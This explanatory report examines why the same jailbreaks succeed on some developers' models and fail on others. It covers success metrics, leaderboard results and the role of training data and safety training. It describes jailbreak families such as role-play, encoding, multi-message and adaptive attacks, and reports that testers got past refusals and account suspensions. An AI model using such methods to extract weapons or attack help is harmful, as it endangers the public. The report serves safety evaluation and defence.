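# Why the same jailbreak succeeds on some developers' AI models and fails on others

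## What it means for one jailbreak to succeed on one model and fail on another

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI system give help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and they usually put further defences around the models they run on their own servers. Jailbreaks get past some developers' defences far more often than others'. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) drew on one pool of 1,500 jailbreaks to test four developers' flagship models for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found many on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Anthropic's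 Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The developer controls some of the steps that produce a result like this, and the tester controls others. A difference at any step can change the number. The obvious explanation, that two of the companies built safer products than the other two, may well be right, but differences in testing could also contribute.

### How a model learns to refuse

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers make a model in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, which gradually picks up the patterns in them. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, including text about poisons or malware if the training data contained it. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, either by training it further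 on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge rather than removing that knowledge, so a jailbreak may still bring it out. Because refusal is learned, an unfamiliar wording or format may fail to trigger it. Developers choose different examples and rewards, so a jailbreak that works on one model may use wording that another has learned to refuse.

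### From request to score

Testers usually attack a whole system, not just a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The other parts of a system can determine whether a jailbreak works. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5, the one for general use, differs in having additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A jailbreak could fail on Fable 5 and succeed on Mythos 5, even though the underlying model is the same. The useful unit of comparison is therefore the whole system being tested, including the model, its filters, its instructions and its settings.

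Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests and one jailbreak. The tester applies the jailbreak to a request and sends the result to the developer's servers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. An input filter, a classifier separate from the model, may first estimate whether the text asks for something harmful. If the filter blocks the text, the model never receives it.

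Text that passes goes to the model together with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that carry more authority than the user's message. The developer or a business that builds on the model may write these instructions, and an attacker with API access sometimes can too. They measurably affect how the model responds. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Given the system prompt and the user's message, the model either refuses or starts to write an answer.

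An output filter screens that answer, often while the model is still producing it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paired an input filter with an output filter that checks the answer as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the answer alongside the request, since an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on its safety tests of that model, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. When they detect a warning pattern, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears or blocks it.

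If an answer gets through, the tester passes it to a judge, which is a person, a rule or an AI model that decides whether the answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge is part of the test and doesn't protect anyone, but it is easy to confuse with a filter because the same program can do either job. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for instance, used Llama Guard 3, a classifier made for safeguarding, as its judge. Timm and colleagues used three automated evaluators, one each to score how fully the answer complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on the list.

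Other testers define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) scores each answer as a success or a failure, and counts answers that people had labelled "partially successful" as successes. The choice of scoring method can affect the result more than all the earlier steps combined. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests many times, a check that looked only for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, while an AI judge gave 50%.

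The last step is to calculate the attack success rate. Suppose the input filter stops 40 of the 100 requests, the model refuses half of the remaining 60, and the output filter blocks 20 of the 30 answers. Ten answers reach the judge, which marks eight as harmful, so the attack success rate is 8%. Without the filters, the model receives all 100 requests and refuses half of them. If the judge again marks four in five answers as harmful, the rate is 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same model can have two very different correct scores, depending on whether the test includes its filters.

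In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say a jailbreak should count as successful only if the request passes the input filter, the answer passes the output filter, and the judge finds that the answer meets the harmful goal. They criticised earlier evaluations for testing only the model. Some developers still do this deliberately. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in its GPT-6 Astra card without its production safeguards, and it warns in the card that the tests measure only one layer of its defences. Even a test that includes both filters omits some safeguards. Anthropic, for example, lists access controls and offline monitoring among its safeguards, and if a developer bans an account the day after a successful jailbreak, the score doesn't reflect the ban.

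### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which the judge marks the jailbreak as successful. If a tester tries each of 100 requests ten times and the jailbreak works exactly once on 30 of them, the rate is 30% of requests but 3% of attempts. Xin and colleagues divide by the number of harmful goals, while *Breaking the Assumptions* divides by the number of conversations. OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that the model withstood, so a higher number is better.

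Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It suggests a fraction of attacks, but most studies compute the fraction of goals that an attacker achieved, and they define achieving a goal in several ways. One way is to try a whole set of jailbreaks on each request and count the request as a success if any of them works. Another is to compute a separate rate for each jailbreak and report the highest. If two jailbreaks each work on a different half of the requests, the first method gives an attack success rate of 100% and the second gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found well-known studies that used the same label, "Top-1", for both methods.

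The success rate of a single fixed jailbreak is the useful measure for explaining why it works on one developer's model and fails on another's. If testers can choose the best of many jailbreaks for each request, two systems can have the same success rate even though entirely different jailbreaks worked on them.

### The quantity one wants and the rate one observes

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft borrow their main distinction from statistics and from measurement theory in the social sciences. They illustrate it with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These percentages are beyond dispute as a description of the patients in the trial. They are only evidence for the further claim that the treatment would help other patients. Calling the treatment better is a third claim, which also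 depends on side effects, cost, and whether three-year survival is the right outcome to measure.

Attack success rates invite the same slide. "The jailbreak worked on 40% of our requests on system A and 8% on system B" is a description. "System B is safer" goes well beyond it. What would support the larger claim is a quantity that nobody observes directly, the probability that the attack succeeds on a request of the relevant kind. To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues require three things, which together they call a probabilistic threat model:

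- success criteria, which state exactly what sort of answer would count as harmful for a given request;
- a distribution of requests, which states what kinds of harmful goals are of interest and in what proportions;
- conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker may develop the jailbreak on the target itself.

In symbols, let P be a harmful request drawn from the distribution D, let τ(P) be the same request after the jailbreak has transformed it, and let L be the system, so that L(τ(P)) is its answer. Let s be the ideal success criterion, equal to 1 when an answer really is harmful with respect to the request and 0 when it is not. The wanted quantity, under the stated conditions, is

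α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

The tester has neither s nor D. The tester has a judge, J, which makes mistakes, and a list of n requests, P₁ to Pₙ. The observed rate for one attempt at each request is

ASR = (1/n) × [ J(L(τ(P₁)), P₁) + … + J(L(τ(Pₙ)), Pₙ) ].

Comparing two developers means determining whether α is larger for one's system than for the other's. The observed rates help only to the extent that the judge's verdicts match the criterion and the list represents the kinds of request that matter.

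An evaluator could measure α almost perfectly and still learn nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus".

Comparing success rates requires this extra care, but showing that a system can be jailbroken does not. A tester who shows that one jailbreak drew real weapons instructions out of a system has proved that the system is vulnerable, however rarely the jailbreak works. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such existence proofs from their argument.

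### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two quantities we want to measure must be worth comparing. Nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, but it is easy to make a similar mistake in jailbreak testing. Success rates for a bare model and for a model behind filters measure different things, as do rates for one attempt and for the best of many. Which rate is right depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a criminal could get out of a product needs the rate for the whole system, while someone studying safety training needs the rate for the bare model. If one developer reports one kind of rate and its rival reports the other, the figures aren't comparable. OpenAI cautions against comparing the scores in its latest card even with those in its own earlier cards, because its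 policies, graders and datasets have changed. Scores from two different companies' cards have even less in common.

The condition also rules out some comparisons within a single study. Testers often report that a system is weaker on one type of harm than another, but they rarely check that the requests for each type are equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

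The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate must soundly measure the quantity it stands for. A poor list of requests can violate this condition before any jailbreak is applied. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely cited evaluation by Chu and colleagues that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Between 31% and 52% of these, depending on the model, counted as successes with no jailbreak at all. Many of the requests were ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly have violated OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Whether a model answers such questions shows very little about how well it resists attack. To avoid this problem, Timm and colleagues had two outside experts rate each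 of their more technical requests, and checked that the models refused almost all of the requests when no jailbreak was used.

If the judge misgrades one developer's answers more often than another's, equally safe systems will get different scores.

Larger tests reduce random error, but not the error from unsuitable requests or a biased judge, each of which pushes the result in the same direction every time. With 100 independent requests and a true success rate of 50%, the observed rate will fall within about ten percentage points of the true rate in 95 tests out of 100. Using 400 requests would halve that margin.

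Giving every system the same test is the usual remedy, but it doesn't guarantee that the results are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues point to benchmarks that leak into training data. If a developer has trained its system on the test, the score no longer measures the same thing. The same problem arises when one developer has already seen a jailbreak and trained its model against it.

### Where a gap can come from

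An observed gap between two developers can have several sources, including the model's pretraining data and safety training, the filters around the model, and the history of the attack. That history includes which models the attackers used to develop it and which developers have since defended against it. For example, the fixed set of jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's card came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to break its earlier models, so the company says those earlier models' lower scores are to be expected.

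Test settings are a fourth source. Cisco, the networking company, found that attacks spread over several messages had a success rate 44.83 percentage points lower when the model Grok 4.1 Fast had its reasoning mode on, with the rest of the evaluation unchanged. The judge is a fifth source, and chance is the last. Chance affects which requests are chosen and how the model responds, since it can refuse an input once and answer the same input the next time.

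A gap in a jailbreak's success between two systems reflects a real difference in protection when it comes from the models and filters the developers built. The attack's history, the settings, the judge and chance can each create a gap between two equally well-defended systems, or hide one between systems that differ. Settings are partly the developer's responsibility, because developers choose their products' defaults. A weakness that appears at the default settings therefore belongs to the product, while one that appears only at a setting the tester picked may have little bearing on what most users would encounter.

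## How large the measured differences between developers are

In 2026 several teams put more than one developer's systems through the same jailbreaks. The widest gap came from FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues assembled their jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three core components can each carry a harmful request alone. The others strengthen an attack, for example by encoding the request or sending a fixed follow-up message after the first answer. A program drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, spread evenly over the core components. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, built another 500 by hand, using a sense of what usually works but not tailoring the attacks to any one model.

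The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous regardless of why someone asked, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Trying every jailbreak on every request with all four systems would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team screened the jailbreaks in three stages. A jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. The first stage probably discards few good jailbreaks, since one that works on 75% of requests would pass it about 97% of the time.

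Each jailbreak went through the screen separately for each system and domain. If it was universal in at least one domain, it counted once towards that system's total.

| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | 95% interval for the share | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen ones | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 | $58 |
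| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 | none found |

The intervals show how much chance in the random sampling could have moved each share. The intervals for Grok and Gemini don't overlap with each other or with the two zeros, so chance is a poor explanation for the order. The expert's jailbreaks are not a random sample, so no such interval applies to them, but the systems rank in the same order. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in either set. The automated evaluators missed about 24% of real successes in a validation sample, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

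### What zero out of 1,000 allows

If a share p of the combinations in the whole pool is universal against Claude Fable 5, a random draw of 1,000 would miss all of them with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The Wilson interval, which Timm and colleagues use, gives a slightly higher upper limit of 0.38%. That rules out a weakness as common as Gemini's. But 0.38% of 100 million is 380,000, so the result is compatible with hundreds of thousands of working jailbreaks in the same pool. It also doesn't show which of the two unbroken systems is stronger.

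A count of universal jailbreaks could also hide partial successes, since it excludes a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests in a domain. Some evidence suggests there were few to hide. When the team validated its evaluators, people read 100 randomly chosen attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 against GPT-5.5. After a second, blind review of the disputed cases, they found no real success against either model. Both models were older than the ones on the leaderboard, and 100 attempts can't exclude a success rate of about 3%, but any partial successes would have to be rare.

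The dollar figures need more careful interpretation than the counts. The $58 and $278 are the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so ten slight variations on one idea count as ten finds. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries candidates one by one, drops the weak ones early and stops at the first that works, and they corrected this estimate for near-duplicates. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Different assumptions changed the amounts considerably but never changed how the models ranked by cost.

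For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is "more than $14,200" in every domain. This is a statistical lower bound from a search that found no universal jailbreak, not a measured cost. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same lower bound in biology, where random search also found no universal jailbreak against them. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a spread of more than a hundredfold, which compares a measured cost with this lower bound. The post also gives $58 as enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested, but the full results show no universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 in biology.

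### Differences between domains

Biology is also where Grok changed most between versions. The expert's set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many as the older one, and its total under random search went up. A single number for Grok would therefore make the newer version look worse and hide its improvement in biology.

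The random and expert-chosen jailbreaks tended to succeed in the same domains on the two weaker systems. Across the ten pairs of system and domain, the rank correlation between the two sets' average success rates was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. This is a small sample, and both sets use the same components. Still, if the pattern of weak domains had depended on which combinations the program happened to draw, the expert's set would probably have produced a different one.

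### Why adaptive attacks could change the picture

The leaderboard used only jailbreaks that were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which query the target repeatedly and adjust to its answers, because a separate search against each live system would have cost too much at this scale. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

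Leaving out adaptive attacks matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that scored zero. Adaptive attacks could show that these models can be broken with resources that a determined attacker would commit, which would narrow their lead over Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could also reveal a difference between the two models, which the fixed jailbreaks couldn't do. They can't make Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro look any stronger, because simpler methods already break both.

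### Newer models and other testers

Developers have released newer models since July. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests new releases with jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical and biological weapons, and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance on the chemical test at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

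OpenAI and Google appear together in several such tests, so comparing them can show whether the size of a gap is consistent from one test to the next. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models against single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages. The last column below compares odds, the chance that an attack succeeds divided by the chance that it fails.

| Test | OpenAI's system | Google's system | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
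|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, single message | GPT-5.4: 2.74% | Gemini 3 Pro: 18.10% | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Cisco, several messages | GPT-5.4: 24.68% | Gemini 3 Pro: 73.35% | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Gray Swan, chemical weapons | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% | Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Google's system failed more often in all three rows, as it did on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The size of the difference depends on how it is calculated. Moving from one message to several widened the gap in Cisco's results from 15 percentage points to 49, but cut the ratio of the failure rates by more than half. The ratio of the odds stayed almost the same, because the move multiplied both systems' odds of failure by about 12.

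That pattern does not hold for all the models Cisco tested. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite had a success rate 34.74 percentage points lower when they used several messages than when they used one. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, with the multi-message rate higher for some and lower for others. A ranking of models based on single-message attacks can therefore change when attackers send several messages.

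F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, publishes a security index on which higher scores are better. In July 2026, the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, while their average scores on capability tests clustered between about 38% and 53%. Index points are not success rates, so this gap can't be compared with those in the table, but Anthropic and SpaceXAI are again at opposite ends. Cisco and F5 both sell security products, which gives them a reason to find weaknesses but no obvious reason to favor one developer over another.

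### MLCommons' test of open-weight models

All these systems except a few in the wider rankings are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The differences are less clear-cut for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They chose the models by recent downloads, taking at most one per developer in each of two size classes. The three smaller models were Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger models were Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

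The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories ranging from violent crime to defamation. The testers sent each request to each system, first unaltered and then inside single-message jailbreaks of known types. Eleven jailbreaks count towards the results. The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the percentage of safe answers to plain requests minus the percentage of safe answers to jailbroken ones. If a system answers 90% of plain requests safely and 70% of jailbroken ones, its gap is 20 points.

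Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 points. Almost all of that rise came from the three smaller models, whose gaps averaged about 21 points. These averages imply that the average gap for the five larger models was close to zero or slightly negative. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning their share of unsafe answers fell under attack.

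Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the negative gaps but can't yet choose between them. A model may misunderstand a disguised request and give a harmless answer, or the judge may fail to decode a harmful answer. A model may also have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it whatever it contains. That would be real resistance to those attacks, but it might not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

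DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative gap but was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. In May 2026 FAR.AI attacked the model with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken copy of the model to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

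The two results can both be right, because MLCommons averages over its eleven jailbreaks while an attacker needs only one that works. If one jailbreak always worked on a system and the other ten never did, the system's rate of unsafe answers under attack would be 9.1%, with each jailbreak weighted equally. That is below the average rate of 11.08% for plain requests, so a system on which one jailbreak always works could still have a negative gap. Success rates varied widely between types of attack. Averaged over the eight systems, role-play and template jailbreaks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and jailbreaks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small alterations of the text were between 12.0% and 14.9%.

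The effect of jailbreaks also varied by type of harm. Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The rates under attack for all 11 categories were within eight points of each other. A jailbreak has the most refusals to undo in the categories where models refuse plain requests most reliably. A system can therefore have a low Resilience Gap because it was already unsafe without a jailbreak, so interpreting the gap also requires the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests.

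The benchmark is also hard to use for comparing developers. Google's larger model had a negative gap, while its smaller one was in the size class that averaged about 21 points, so knowing that a model was Google's would not have helped predict its gap. OpenAI and Google also rank in the opposite order from the tests of closed systems, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. A rate near 11% measured on 264 requests has a margin of error of about four points either way, although comparing the same requests in both conditions reduces the effect of this on the gap. In validation, the judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Partly for that reason, MLCommons doesn't publish each system's results by type of harm or attack, so outsiders can't see whether a particular jailbreak worked on one model and failed on another.

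The average gap was much larger in the benchmark's first version. In 2025 MLCommons tested 39 text models. Under attack, 35 of them received a lower grade, and safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the later, smaller figure as progress, because the models, requests, jailbreaks and judge all changed between versions.

### The Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index covering 56 models on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers, so a gap between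 the two groups partly reflects whether classifiers were present.

The index also counts how often models answer harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The score is a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on refusals of harmful requests. This is useful for choosing a product, but it obscures differences in resistance to jailbreaks. If refusals counted double, a system that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A system that refused 90% and answered 88% would get the same score, despite complying with ten times as many harmful requests. To compare how well each developer's models resist jailbreaks, a reader needs the score for the jailbreak test by itself.

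### Why the GAO tests cannot rank the chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative agency of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, all four produced feasible plans for serious attacks, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO's testers got around these measures with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms turned it into a workable plan within hours rather than weeks or months.

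This is strong evidence that none of the four products was secure. It also covers account suspensions, which API tests usually miss. But it can't show which product was weakest, because two platforms received a scenario about a bomb and the other two received one about the electrical grid. If the bomb plans had taken longer to extract, the reason might have been the subject rather than the chatbot. GAO assigned the scenarios at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). This prevents testers from choosing convenient pairings, but with only two platforms per scenario, it can't separate the platform's effect from the task's.

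GAO also reports the same outcome for all four platforms, which each produced a usable plan. If each result is treated as a single trial, one success is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 5% to 100%, so the four successes could hide a gap as wide as FAR.AI's. Completion times might have distinguished the platforms, but GAO gives only the common limit of 12 hours and cautions that the time depends on the topic and the user's experience. Its results also label the platforms A to D without identifying the company behind each one.

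GAO's successes against Claude and ChatGPT are consistent with the zeros that FAR.AI found in July. GAO used the products available in spring and needed only one plan from each, and its testers could keep trying after a refusal. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak only if one fixed method worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain.

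## What training data and safety training contribute

FAR.AI and GAO tested finished products, so any difference between two products reflects the combined effect of everything their developers did differently, from choosing the training data to adding filters. To isolate the effect of one ingredient, researchers train several otherwise identical models and attack them all the same way. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models with between one and seven billion parameters, much smaller than today's flagships. The experiments can show what an ingredient does, but not how much of it a particular company used.

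### Removing hazardous material before training

Before pretraining, a developer can delete documents on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns what they contain. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats, and the team removed these documents, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and restored the ones that looked harmless. This two-step procedure used less than 1% as much computing power as training did.

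The team then asked the models harmless questions about subjects such as virology, close to what a bioweapons maker would need to know. When the models couldn't compare possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also largely resisted relearning the missing subject during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about it. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

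A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model lacks. A model trained on filtered data may still agree to help and then give a wrong or empty answer. The jailbreak would then fail by FAR.AI's criteria but succeed by the standard of a judge that checks only for compliance.

Filtering training data fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer along with the question, the models answered well. The researchers add that the model probably gives limited extra help here, since a person who can search for the passage could read it directly.

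Filtering also seems to do little to reduce a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Two other teams had removed toxic and generally harmful text, and found that after safety training their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a laboratory method appears in few documents and can be removed by deleting them, whereas willingness to help with something harmful doesn't depend on any precise fact. They also suspect that a model may need some exposure to harmful material to recognise it.

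An experiment by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, fits this explanation. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of them only on safe text. For the others, they mixed in refusal examples and harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, starting either at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through. Before any later safety training, the model pretrained only on safe text complied with harmful requests most often.

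The timing mattered much less for jailbreaks. Sam and colleagues attacked each model with strings of characters that a program had optimised against it. When the models generated text normally, the attacks worked about equally well regardless of when the safety material was introduced. The timing made a difference only under a special procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to a warning tag, which the models had learned in pretraining. A change in pretraining can therefore make a model safer on plain requests while barely changing its resistance to jailbreaks.

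Outsiders can't easily tell how much filtering training data protects flagship models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked companies' safeguards with their cooperation. The institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Filtering had evidently not left these systems knowing much less than the unprotected model, though that model may have been trained on equally filtered data.

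### How a model's capability affects its resistance

A model can withstand a disguised request by failing to understand it, which is one possible reason for the negative gaps in MLCommons' test. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading resilience scores alongside capability scores, since a system that does nothing is trivially safe. In their benchmark, however, the smaller models lost more of their safety under attack than the larger ones. The capability that helps a model follow a disguised request can also help it recognise the request's purpose.

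*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall effect by having AI models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that they would act as attackers. These models wrote jailbreaks for 29 target models and revised them based on the targets' answers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any attempt worked, and the researchers kept the best result from four attack methods. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

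The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. Targets became gradually harder to break as their scores approached that level, and much harder above it. The target's score accounted for 83% of the variation in attack success between targets (R² = 0.83). This figure excludes four early Llama models from Meta, which resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted.

The team also modelled attack success as a function of the gap between attacker and target. For an attacker with exam score a and a target with score t, their median curve is

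logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79,

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). By this formula, an attacker that scores 62% would break a target that scores 85% on about 5% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues assume a score of 89.8% for a human attacker, who would succeed against the same target on about 49%.

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Its data came from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The institute compared the average success rate of selected attacks on each model with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.097), and the more capable models were slightly more robust. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the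 paper on what appears to be the same competition, also reports little or no consistent correlation.

The two results are more consistent than they look from the numbers. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, attacks failed partly because none of the attackers was as capable as the best targets. The institute's human attackers were probably more skilled. The study's targets also ranged from a model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, so differences in capability could have a large effect. The institute concentrates on the most advanced models, which are closer in capability.

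Panfilov and colleagues also reduced the differences between developers by giving every target model the same safety instructions and leaving the four early Llama models out of the fit. They suspect that unusually intensive safety training made those four so robust. That explanation is consistent with the institute's conclusion that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a developer puts into them.

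Capability is thus a plausible explanation for differences between a small model and a flagship, but a poor one for differences between flagships. In F5's ranking, models with similar capability scores were at opposite ends of the security index. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, describes a difference within a single model, which capability can't explain. His team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in defending against biological misuse, though such misuse may also be easier to block without refusing legitimate users.

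### Refusal examples and preference training

Safety training usually begins with examples of good answers to harmful requests, typically refusals, written by people or other models. For a request x and an example answer y, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to increase log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. In a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, π_ref, and trains the model to increase

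log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The expression in square brackets grows when the better answer gains probability relative to the frozen copy or the worse answer loses it. The logistic function σ makes further gains count for less once the gap is large, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. If the better answers to harmful requests are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

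Both methods should stop plain harmful requests and disguises that resemble the examples. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the classic account of why these methods fail. One reason is competing objectives. Developers also train models to follow instructions and be helpful, and some jailbreaks, such as role-play, exploit conflicts between that training and the training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, in which a request takes a form, such as encoded text, that the model can understand from pretraining but that the safety examples never covered.

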